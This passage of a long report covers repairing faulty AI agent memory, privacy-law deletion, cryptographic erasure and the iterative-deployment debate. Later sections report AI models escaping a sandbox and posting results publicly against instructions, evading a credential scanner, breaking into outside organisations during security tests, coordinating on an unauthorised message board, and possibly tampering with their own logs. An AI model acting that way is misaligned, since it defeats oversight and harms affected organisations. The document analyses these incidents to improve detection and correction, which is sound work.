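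They ran the method on 150 artificial cases in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o. They also tested simpler repairs, including one in which a language model acts as judge and decides what to delete and redo. A case counts as recovered if the agent then gives the right answer. To see whether the repair lasted, they loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the user's last request. The fourth column multiplies the two results to estimate how many of all cases were repaired and stayed repaired:

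| Repair | Recovered | Failed again, among recovered cases | Lasting repairs | Sound entries kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | about 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete the entries used in affected steps | 34.0% | 43.1% | about 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Language model as judge | 77.3% | 12.1% | about 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | about 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
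| The same, replaying nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | about 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Dependency-guided repair fixed the most answers at first, but the judge achieved more lasting repairs. The ranking on lasting repairs varied by model. The two methods were about level with Gemini 3.6 Flash, and dependency-guided repair was ahead with Qwen3.6-27B, at about 62% against 49%. Each combination ran only once.

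Replaying nearly everything gave the best lasting result but took about four times as many model calls as the targeted version. Twenty-four calls is a small amount of work for the wholesaler after nine late invoices, so the broader replay is probably worth it for a single known error. It would be harder to justify for thousands of repairs a day, or when the steps include payments that the software can't safely repeat.

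Most of the relapses involved outdated entries. Among recovered cases of this kind, 78.1% failed again, compared with 15.8% for summaries that had drifted from their sources and none for planted values. In these outdated cases, the memory contained the old fact but not the new one. Deleting the old fact therefore probably left a fresh agent with nothing to answer from, unless the replay had also stored the new fact.

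Two features of the test make repair look easier than it would be on 1 July. The test identified the faulty entries for the software, so it didn't have to find A. The software also rarely had to remove an entry like B or C. Of the 143 derived entries it considered, it classified 141 as having other support, and it quarantined none.

That judgement was lenient because one unaffected source is enough to keep a whole entry, even if the source supports only part of it. Under this rule, profile B could stay in use with the wrong payment terms because its address is sound, unless the replay happened to rewrite the profile. Wang and colleagues give a similar example of a travel plan that is kept because one source supports the destination, even though that source doesn't support the budget. Storing one fact per entry would avoid this problem too.

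On a second set of 50 cases, most of them with several faulty entries, the method recovered 68.0%, the next best 54.0% and the judge 26.0%. The judge's good result in the first test may therefore not hold when several entries are faulty.

### When the agent has to find the bad entry

An ordinary user is more likely to ask the agent to clean up its memory than to give it a list of faulty entries. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested such requests in *MEMSECBENCH*, using 310 cases in which a harmful entry might end up in an agent's memory. If it did, they later gave the agent a general cleanup request, worded the same in every case, that didn't identify the entry. They ran the cases on 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three language models.

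On average, the agents removed or neutralised the bad content in 86.3% of the cases where it had been stored. They preserved all the required good entries in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In roughly a third of the successful removals, the agent also lost something it should have kept. Losing even one required entry counts as a failure, so the test doesn't measure how much the agents lost.

The differences between configurations are more useful to someone choosing an agent than the average. With the same memory system (A-MEM) and model (GPT-5.5), repairs succeeded in 93.3% of cases in the agent program OpenClaw and 24.0% in Hermes. The difference came from the agent program and the way it connected to the memory, so a company would have to test the complete agent it plans to use. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per configuration. A language model judged most of the results and agreed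 with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

In one example, a supplier's temporary payment procedure is valid until 30 June. The agent stores the procedure without its end date and uses it for an invoice in July, so the money goes to an old account. A good repair removes the expired procedure and keeps the supplier's other preferences. Losing the end date is much the same mistake as losing the words "for one order", though in this example an attacker had planted the procedure.

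### Removing everything from one source

Another approach is to delete every entry from a source that has turned out to be unreliable. Munirathinam tested this with PurgeBench, a benchmark that puts 30 bad entries into a memory and scores each clean-up from 0 to 1:

score = 2ER/(E + R) × N

Here E is the share of bad entries removed, R is the share of useful memory retained, and N measures how well the clean-up prevents bad content from returning. Doing nothing makes E zero and wiping the memory makes R zero, so both score zero overall.

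Deleting entries by source scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures. Scanning the text for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the bad entries read like ordinary facts. This result supports keeping provenance, but an independent test would be more convincing, because Munirathinam built both the benchmark and memorywire, the software whose source field the best procedure uses.

Every automatic procedure that left the rest of the memory intact failed on entries that mixed a bad instruction with a true fact from a trusted source. Deleting such an entry also removes the fact, and keeping it leaves the instruction in force. Memorywire's recovery tool sets suspected cases aside for a person to review. It can also list every planned action before it runs, and its deletions are reversible by default, which is sensible because repairs often remove too much.

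For the wholesaler, whether this works depends on which source is chosen. Deleting everything from outside the company would remove hundreds of correct facts about customers, while deleting only what came from the email of 3 March would remove A, B and C. The operator would then have to restore the address from its own entry. Profile B is also a mixed entry, although no attacker made it one.

### Planted errors and gradual ones

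In most of these experiments, researchers insert the error themselves, so they know which entry is wrong, when it arrived and what the right answer is, and can score a repair exactly. They also tend to choose errors that do visible damage, whereas an ordinary error may go months without affecting anything that anyone checks. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept a case only if the error changed the agent's final answer and affected at least one later step.

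Entry A falls between the two. Nobody planted it, but it began with a single misreading on one day, so an operator can trace and replace it like a planted error. The closest match in these tests is the drifted summaries. Dependency-guided repair recovered 95.0% of them, but 15.8% of the recovered cases failed again. However, each of those summaries had one inserted mistake, and the entries it summarised were usually still correct.

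A gradual error may not come from one bad entry. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) examines a typical cause, in which a note loses a verb's hint that something is temporary. If a customer writes "we're using the Leeds warehouse", the agent may store "uses the Leeds warehouse". Hardly anyone would call that note false, but after several rewrites it may become a rule to send every delivery to Leeds, and no single step would stand out as the one to reverse.

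The methods above handle such errors poorly. MemoRepair needs a bad entry to start from, and dependency-guided repair needs a list of bad entries. Checks for independent support can also mislead, because a hundred entries that have each lost a small qualification may seem to confirm one another. An operator who withdrew everything that depended on any of these entries could lose most of the memory.

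It is more promising to set the degraded summaries aside and write new ones from the original emails. There is a little evidence for this in the puzzle experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where notes distilled in a single pass did no harm but repeatedly rewritten ones did. Nobody has to identify the first bad entry, but the wholesaler must still have the emails, and the model could misread them again.

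There is little evidence on whether these repairs last once the agent resumes learning. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, drew on a collection of 683 papers and found few tests of whether a repair reached the entries derived from a bad one, or of what happened after the agent started updating its memory again. Wang and colleagues check for relapses by repeating one request in a fresh agent. The wholesaler would need to know whether the 60-day terms were still gone in September, after two more months of emails, rewritten profiles and payment records that include nine late invoices.

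## Can the history be kept when people may demand deletion?

Every method for tracing and repairing entry A depends on old material, such as the write log, earlier snapshots and the email of 3 March. Privacy law may let a person demand that the wholesaler delete some of it. A rollback can also undo a deletion. If a former customer had her phone number erased in May, restoring the snapshot of 3 March would bring it back.

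### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. Suppose the customer in entry A trades under her own name, so her address and payment terms are personal data.

Article 16 gives her the right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed. She could demand that the wholesaler add the missing limit to one order. It is less clear whether she could demand a change to the write log, because the line for 3 March accurately records what the agent stored, even though the stored claim was wrong. Keeping an old snapshot unchanged is harder to defend, because a rollback could put the wrong terms back into use.

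Article 17 gives her a right to erasure. The Spanish tax agency's page *Right of deletion* sets out the grounds. For example, a company must erase data it no longer needs for the original purpose, or data it holds only by consent once the person withdraws that consent. There are exceptions for free expression, legal obligations, public health, archives and research, and legal claims. The wholesaler may well have to keep the email for its accounts. But an exception covers only the data necessary for its purpose, so profile B and the old snapshots would need their own justification.

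The GDPR dates from 2016 and doesn't mention agent memory. It is sensible to keep old versions for a while in case someone has to undo a mistake, but how long a regulator or court would accept that reason is unsettled.

### What the AI Act requires companies to log

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep records. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, says high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for companies that use such systems.

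These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices

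Systems on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that only sends payment reminders probably isn't high-risk, but one that decides which sole traders get credit could be.

Article 12 doesn't settle whether a write to memory is an event the system must log. If an agent writes itself a new rule for assessing applicants, it is hard to see how anyone could monitor the agent without a record of that write. But the record could identify the rule without repeating personal details.

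It is also unsettled which law prevails when someone asks a company to erase part of a required log. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that a company must keep by law, but the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies only where data-protection law doesn't provide otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, includes the general rule that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. That rule favours the person's rights but doesn't resolve the question, because the exception is also part of the GDPR.

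Some companies make both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The EU's AI Office can also order these companies to retain any data it considers necessary for checking compliance, which could include memory entries that users have asked them to delete.

### Where deleted content remains

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who sends her agent a message with her new door code, 74200. By the end of the day, the agent has stored the code twice, in a daily summary and as a separate fact. A week later, it uses the summary to write a profile entry. If Alice then has her message deleted, the code may still be in the fact, the summary, the profile, the search index and last night's backup.

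In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user asks an agent in conversation to forget something. They generated 50 long histories containing 135 such requests, plus a version of each history without the requests to check that the system had stored the information. To pass, a system had to withhold the information even when asked trick questions, keep unrelated facts and still learn similar new ones. None of the six memory systems passed on more than 1.5% of the requests with any of the three language models tested.

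This standard is strict because one wrong answer fails the whole request, but many systems barely responded to the requests. A plain vector store saved each request as another message. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 forgot none of the single facts it was asked to forget. LangMem sometimes deleted too much, including a street address nobody had asked it to remove.

Replacing a fact worked better. With the two stronger models, every system returned the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But when asked trick questions, no system kept the old value hidden more than 30.5% of the time. A memory system can therefore appear to have made a correction while the old data is still recoverable.

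A delete function removes the entry itself more reliably, but copies can survive. Ameur and colleagues gave Mem0 two messages containing three secrets, then deleted every matching memory. No active memory contained a secret afterwards, but all three were still in Mem0's files. One reason is that Mem0 writes the old text of each deleted memory to a history table. That table would help an investigator, but it keeps text that Alice would want erased.

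Ohrimenko (2026) found in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that language models failed to delete information even when their replies indicated that it had been forgotten. Removing only the messages that matched a deletion request wasn't enough, because later messages had repeated or relied on them. Ding and colleagues point out that caches can hold further copies, since software often stores recent prompts to save time.

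Embeddings keep content in a less obvious form. Many vector databases mark a deleted entry as hidden but leave its embedding on disk. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 entries from the database ChromaDB and then extracted all 500 embeddings from its files. A program that turns embeddings back into approximate text recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, so the risk depends heavily on the kind of text. The attacker also needs access to the files or a backup.

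Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that hiding an entry from searches does not meet the EU's standard for erasure. The guidance they cite concerns search engines, so it is unclear whether it applies to agent memory. Still, if someone can recover a name from an embedding, it is hard to argue that the embedding contains no personal data.

Deletion can leave a weaker trace in search results. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting an entry shifted the set of texts a search returned, and that five queries were enough to detect the shift with 61.1% accuracy. Some shift is unavoidable because another text takes the deleted one's place, and detecting it reveals much less than reading the deleted text would.

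Information can also keep influencing an agent after its text is deleted. At the wholesaler, rule C would continue to delay reminders after the email and the profile were gone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes leftovers that are readable from those that still affect decisions and those that let someone reconstruct the original. Removing information from the model doesn't help if the memory still contains it. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), adding persistent memory raised five of six models' scores on material they had been trained to forget.

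### Destroying the key instead of the data

With cryptographic erasure, the operator doesn't have to find every copy of an entry to erase it. The software encrypts the entry when writing it, and later deletes the key instead of the text. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable, including those in backups that the operator can't edit. Restoring an old snapshot brings back only unreadable data, unless the snapshot also contains the key.

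Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted embeddings with one key per period and discarded the old key when something had to be deleted. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and their program recovered no personal details afterwards. An ordinary database deletion can leave the key readable on disk, so they recommend storing keys in protected hardware.

However, giving Alice's message and the summary separate keys doesn't solve her problem, because destroying the message's key leaves the summary readable.

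Ameur and colleagues solve this in a system called LinEra by computing each entry's key from the keys of its parents. If the wholesaler's entries had only the parents shown earlier, their keys would be

k(A) = H(k(email), r(A))

k(B) = H(k(A), k(address entry), r(B))

k(C) = H(k(B), r(C))

Here H is a one-way function that turns its inputs into a new key, and r(A) is a secret number specific to entry A. An original source such as the email has no parents, so its key is its secret number. Once nobody can compute k(email), nobody can compute the keys of A, B or C either, even if the operator doesn't know where those entries are.

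The software must therefore be able to delete one secret number while keeping all the others. It computes them from a single master secret, using a tree in which each value produces the two below it. Suppose the tree ends in four numbers, 00, 01, 10 and 11. To delete 01, the software discards the master secret and keeps only 00 and the value that produces 10 and 11. The calculation can't be reversed, so 01 can't be recovered. LinEra's tree has 32 levels, and each deletion adds at most 32 stored values, or about 1.3 kilobytes.

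Ameur and colleagues prove that someone who later steals every file ever stored and the current master secret learns nothing about the content of the forgotten source or anything derived from it. The proof relies on standard assumptions about encryption and requires the software to record everything in the model's context when it wrote an entry as that entry's parents, whether or not the model used it.

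They tested this by planting 71 secrets in ten long conversations, having a 7-billion-parameter model write the memory, and then forgetting the messages that contained the secrets. The table shows how many secrets an attacker with all the files and current keys could still recover, counting cases where only the topic leaked:

| Method | Memory written once per session | Memory written every four messages |
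|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 | 70 |
| Separate keys per entry or period | 67 | 69 |
| LinEra, recording the three most similar texts as parents | 13 | 0 |
| LinEra, recording everything the model saw | 0 | 0 |

The main cost is that LinEra also erases entries that had nothing to do with the secret. If an entry has f source messages behind it and users forget a random share p of all messages, the chance of losing the entry is

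1 − (1 − p)ᶠ

An entry derived from four messages has a 3.9% chance of being lost when 1% of messages are forgotten, and the measured loss was 3.8%. When the model wrote once per session and also read older summaries, entries were derived from an average of about 180 messages, and forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of these entries. The score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8, then rose to 27.9 after the model spent 19 minutes rewriting the lost entries from the surviving material.

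Writing memories from short stretches of conversation seems clearly better, since it also gave better answers before anything was deleted. Existing products may need changes to work this way. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages by default, so forgetting two of six messages left only one of 11 memories. The encryption is fast, and forgetting a message took about 9 milliseconds in a store of a million items.

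LinEra can't erase what the model learned in training, a code that Alice repeated in another message, or copies made before the request. It also leaves each entry's size, time and links to other entries readable. Ameur and colleagues tested models of at most 7 billion parameters. A stronger model might copy more or fewer secrets, but this wouldn't affect the proof.

### What each compromise costs an investigation

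Ding and colleagues note that an operator can't delete data from an append-only log on request without breaking the rule against changing it. An operator who wants both a history and deletion has to accept that one of them will be incomplete.

The simplest compromise is to keep the full history for a fixed period. The wholesaler's error went unnoticed for 120 days, so thirty days, as with Replit's backups, would have been too short, but six months would have been enough. An error that goes unnoticed for longer than the retention period can't be traced through the history, and a time limit alone doesn't satisfy someone who is entitled to immediate erasure.

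A redacted log keeps the fact of a change but removes its content:

```
3 March | entry A added by agent | source: email 5127 | text removed 20 May
```

An investigator could still follow the links from A to the nine invoices, but couldn't see that A had contained "60 days" or compare it with the email. Binary search might fail too, because a version without the entry's text may no longer reproduce the error. The line may still be personal data if the email number can be used to identify the customer.

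A tamper-evident log can allow this kind of redaction if its chain covers a hash of the text instead of the text. But someone could still guess short deleted text from its hash. A five-digit door code, for example, has only 100,000 possible values, so anyone with the hash could hash them all and find the match. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the software destroys that number along with the text.

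Deletion markers, often called tombstones, prevent a restored snapshot from bringing back deleted entries. The software keeps a list of deleted entries and applies it after every restore, before the agent can read anything. The list must be stored outside the memory so that a rollback doesn't revert it. It should identify entries by ID, because a list that repeated a deleted phone number would still be storing it. It also has to cover entries derived from the deleted ones, which again requires lineage.

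Markers cost an investigation the least because the old text is still in the snapshots. For the same reason, they are the weakest form of deletion. Combining them with cryptographic erasure closes that gap but destroys the evidence:

| Compromise | What remains after a deletion request | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed retention period | Everything, until the period ends | All trace of older errors |
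| Redacted log | Times, sources and links | The wording of the deleted entry |
| Deletion markers | Text in old snapshots, hidden from the agent | Little, until the snapshots expire |
| Separate key for each entry | Derived entries and unencrypted links | The wording of the source |
| LinEra | Links, sizes and times, if the operator keeps them | The wording of the source and everything derived from it |

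The wholesaler could reasonably keep full history for six months and a redacted log after that, using markers and key destruction for individual deletion requests. When someone asks it to erase an entry that may also be wrong, the operator should first trace what the entry influenced and list the affected invoices, because after the erasure there may be no way to tell which of them the error delayed. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", which probably leaves enough time for this tracing, but not for keeping the entry until somebody happens to investigate.

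## What does the case for iterative deployment need, and how much of it do these tools supply?

The wholesaler can correct most of what entry A did, even after 120 days. AI developers who practise iterative deployment rely on correction for much more, because they count on each stage to make the next one safer. Critics answer that the most serious faults will leave nobody able to fix them.

### The argument for releasing in stages

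In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, OpenAI says it now expects AI to progress through a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. Developers can then learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt. If AI instead went from toy problems to changing the world in one jump, developers could only practise for that moment by treating today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first held back for fear of misuse.

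The case for iterative deployment allows for releases that go wrong. Its premise is that theory and laboratory tests can't predict every fault, so a developer who keeps a system in the laboratory will miss some. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI has worked out. Altman also says it is not the company's only safety strategy, and expects periods when companies and governments will have to solve serious problems before going further.

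The best evidence for iterative deployment comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods did things that OpenAI's tests had not covered. It had instructions to post some results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another task, it got around a scanner that had blocked its use of a credential.

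OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

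This is a real correction, though OpenAI gives no figures for the replay and the model doesn't repeat the misbehaviour every time. It also helped that few people had access, that they were watching closely, and that an unauthorised public post is easy to recognise as a fault. Entry A had none of these advantages.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the 2025 statement tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. An error that builds up over months provides no such evidence until late.

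### The argument that some failures allow no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the development of AI into the periods before and after an AI becomes able to kill its makers or resist correction. In the earlier period, developers can test the AI and learn from mistakes. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can test their methods only in the earlier period, but the methods have to work in the later one.

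Their example is a co-worker, Bob, whom you might make dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still remove him. His good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army. Training an AI on fake opportunities to seize power has the same weakness, because an AI that can be fooled by fake opportunities is different from the AI that will encounter real ones.

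This argument directly challenges OpenAI's premise because it applies even when progress is gradual. Developers may pass the point in small steps and still find that lessons learned before it fail after it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with spacecraft in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The Mars Observer probe flew for 330 days and lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve had leaked small amounts of fuel and oxidiser vapour for eleven months, which exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned from earlier probes and knew the physics very well, but it had never tested those exact conditions.

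Yudkowsky's other example concerns the repair mechanism itself. Engineers built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth. In November 1982 they sent one to protect its ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so they couldn't undo the mistake and never regained contact.

Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from earlier systems and that many errors are harmless, but he disputes how much of the learning carries over to later ones. A commenter under the essay replies that this is a question of degree, which analogies with spacecraft can't settle. Another reply, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, calls the book's core argument much weaker than its authors claim. OpenAI concedes part of the critics' case in its statement, which lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving"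 among the possible harms and describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive.

Both sides would probably agree that entry A is a recoverable error. But persistent memory makes one part of the critics' argument more pressing. A developer usually tests a model with little or no accumulated memory. After months of use, the agent acts on thousands of entries that no test included, so its working conditions become less like the tested ones even if the model never changes.

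### What a correction requires

A fault in one stage helps to make the next stage safer only if six conditions hold:

| Condition | What memory tools contribute | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the error | Snapshots to test at intervals | Outside records, and people who read the output |
| Someone finds its cause | Write logs, provenance, binary search | An explanation of why the model made the mistake |
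| The state is repairable | Rollback and selective repair | Surviving sources and a correct value |
| The effects are bounded | A list of the actions that relied on the entry | Limits and approvals before the agent acts |
| The lesson reaches other deployments | Logs that others can search | Access to those logs, and changes to the model or software |
| All this happens in time | Faster tracing and repair | Early detection or slower releases |

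Memory tools help most with finding the cause of an error and repairing the state, though a few missing lineage links can leave much of the damage in place. They help least with noticing the error, which the other conditions depend on.

All six conditions also have to hold at once. If each held nine times out of ten, independently, they would all hold only 53% of the time. That may be acceptable for faults like entry A, because someone who misses the fault can try again. A developer facing the kind of failure Yudkowsky and Soares describe would need much better odds.

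The correction of OpenAI's long-running model met some conditions but missed another. The company quickly closed the model's post on GitHub, but other people had already read it. The post described a faster way to train a small language model, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cite it. One was by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had found the post and built on it. The leak did no obvious harm, but pausing or rolling back OpenAI's model could not remove the method from those entries.

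The write log can show that entry A came from one email and led to nine late reminders, but it can't show why the model ignored the words "on this order". The developer needs to know why before it can prevent similar mistakes elsewhere. In the OpenAI case, the useful lesson was that the model recalled instructions poorly. This led to a change in training, which editing one agent's memory could not have achieved.

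### A toy model of delay

A simple model gives some idea of what waiting costs. Suppose that an agent's memory holds N₀ entries and that one of them is wrong. Each new entry draws on k stored entries, and each wrong one among them passes on its error with probability q. If B of the N entries are now contaminated, a new entry draws on kB/N contaminated ones on average. Its own chance of contamination is therefore about kqB/N, as long as bad entries are rare. When the store grows by 1%, the number of bad entries grows by about kq%, which gives

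B ≈ (N/N₀)^(kq)

With k = 3, doubling the store gives 2³ = 8 contaminated entries if every error is passed on, and 2^1.5, or about 3, if half are.

For the wholesaler, suppose the memory held 2,400 entries on 3 March and grew by 20 a day:

| Discovery delay | Entries in memory | Contaminated if q = 1 | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3,000 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 120 days | 4,800 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
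| 360 days | 9,600 | 64 | 8 | 2.3 |

The product kq matters more than either number alone. When kq is above 1, the contaminated share of the memory rises over time. When it is below 1, as in the last column, bad entries still multiply, but sound ones multiply faster, so the contaminated share falls.

The model assumes that the agent draws on entries at random, that k and q stay constant, and that nobody corrects or deletes anything. The first assumption is false because an agent writing about a customer retrieves entries about that customer. An error therefore spreads mostly among related entries, and the relevant store is much smaller. Suppose the agent had 10 entries about this customer in March and 40 in July. With q at 0.5, about 8 of the 40 (20%) would be bad, which is close to the level beyond which the removal audit by Tan and colleagues stopped working. The formula is becoming inaccurate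 at this point, though, because bad entries are no longer rare.

There seem to be no published measurements of k and q for a working agent, so the table illustrates a mechanism and can't be used for prediction. It does show that different practices help in different ways. Rereading the original email when writing a profile lowers q, because the agent gets another chance to notice the limit to one order. Regular tests shorten the delay. A write log changes neither q nor the delay, and only makes the eventual clean-up easier.

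The model also measures delay in writes, not days. An agent that makes 200 writes a day would double this memory in 12 days, so a discovery delay that is tolerable with today's agent could be too long with a faster one.

### Months to find a fault, months between systems

Two disclosures by Anthropic show how long serious faults can go unnoticed even at a company that keeps detailed records. In each, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three such incidents in July, the earliest from April. Its later assessment reports a fourth, which dated from January and was found in August. The delays were about three and seven months, close to the wholesaler's four. These faults occurred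 in test runs, not in stored memory, but they too were in records that nobody had examined for them.

AI systems change a good deal over such periods. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would nearly double in the wholesaler's 120 days and roughly triple in seven months.

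Progress may since have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's scores on a combined capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. At 1.9 times the old speed, 120 days would bring as much progress as seven and a half months used to. Outsiders can't fully check METR's broader conclusions about the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

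Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew heavily on that assessment in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They wrote quickly and warn of possible errors in their modelling. If they are right, an error that an agent stores this December and that goes unnoticed for seven months would be found in the middle of that transition.

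Checking whether a lesson still holds for the newest model may become harder too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A correction can become obsolete when a new model replaces the one that had the fault. Anthropic examined the January incident in less depth than the others, partly because it had found the incident recently and partly because an early version of an older model was involved. That was a sensible use of the investigators' time, but when a developer takes a long time to find an incident, it learns less from it as well as learning later.

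Memory adds the opposite problem, because its errors can outlast the model that made them. Suppose in May the wholesaler moves its agent to a new model that reads emails more carefully. The new model would probably not have written entry A, but it inherits A along with profile B and rule C, and may follow them more reliably than the old model. Testing the new model with an empty memory would suggest that the problem was gone. A company that changes models should also check the stored entries against their sources.

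More time between stages would help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks developers should slow down enough to proceed safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

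Six weeks is about a third of the wholesaler's 120-day discovery delay. A nightly comparison with the accounts would have saved nearly all of that time, so for facts that another system also records, earlier detection gains far more time than releasing six weeks later. Few outside records exist for an agent's habits of judgement, such as how readily it takes risks, so slower releases may be the only way to gain time in those cases.

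### Searching everywhere for a known fault

Defenders of iterative deployment have a good reply to the problem of delay. An error may take months to find the first time, but if the logs have been kept, people can then search every other deployment for it within days.

Anthropic's search is good evidence for this. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The search covered 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, so without the stored records the incidents might never have been discovered.

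The lesson also changed later practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes closer monitoring, better-protected test environments and stricter requirements for outside partners. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. However, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and it is unsure how far results from a simulation apply to real systems.

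However, the first search missed a set of runs that had also had internet access, and Anthropic discovered the omission only while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs such as public web addresses and selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

That search could start from a mechanical sign, but a lost qualification doesn't leave one. The entry "this customer pays in 60 days" looks the same whether it is true or false. Suppose a software company wanted to check 10,000 agents with 2,400 entries each for claims that go further than their sources. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of the sound entries would produce about 240,000 false alarms. At two minutes each, people would need about 8,000 hours to clear them. The program would also need the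 original sources, which many memory systems don't keep.

The developer may also lack access to the memories it needs to search. Anthropic was searching its own test records, but the memories of the wholesaler and other companies contain details of their customers' business. On some workplace products, even the customer's own administrators can't view what an employee's assistant remembers. The developer could instead send each customer a checking program that runs locally and reports only the number of suspect entries. This would let customers benefit from the lesson without the developer collecting private text, provided that they ran the program and had kept the provenance it needs.

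### Agents that can change their own records

All these corrections assume that the records haven't been tampered with. An agent that works with files, code and databases may be able to edit the log of its own memory, in which case the absence of an entry could mean either that nothing happened or that the agent deleted the entry.

An agent that shortens old logs to save space could destroy the evidence as thoroughly as a dishonest one, without intending to hide anything, much as the battery update cut off contact with Viking 1. The software that records and restores memory should therefore run under an account that the agent can't use, and the outside copy of the log's latest hash has to be somewhere the agent can't access. These safeguards depend on the agent staying within its permissions, and OpenAI's long-running model found a way out of its sandbox in an hour. Comparing the log with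 records that other organisations hold, such as a bank's list of payments, adds protection because the agent would have to alter both.

A log that nobody has tampered with can also be incomplete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the Hugging Face break-in and describes agents that coordinated over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. A perfect log of writes to each agent's official memory could miss notes kept there, so investigators would have to look at everything the agents could write to.

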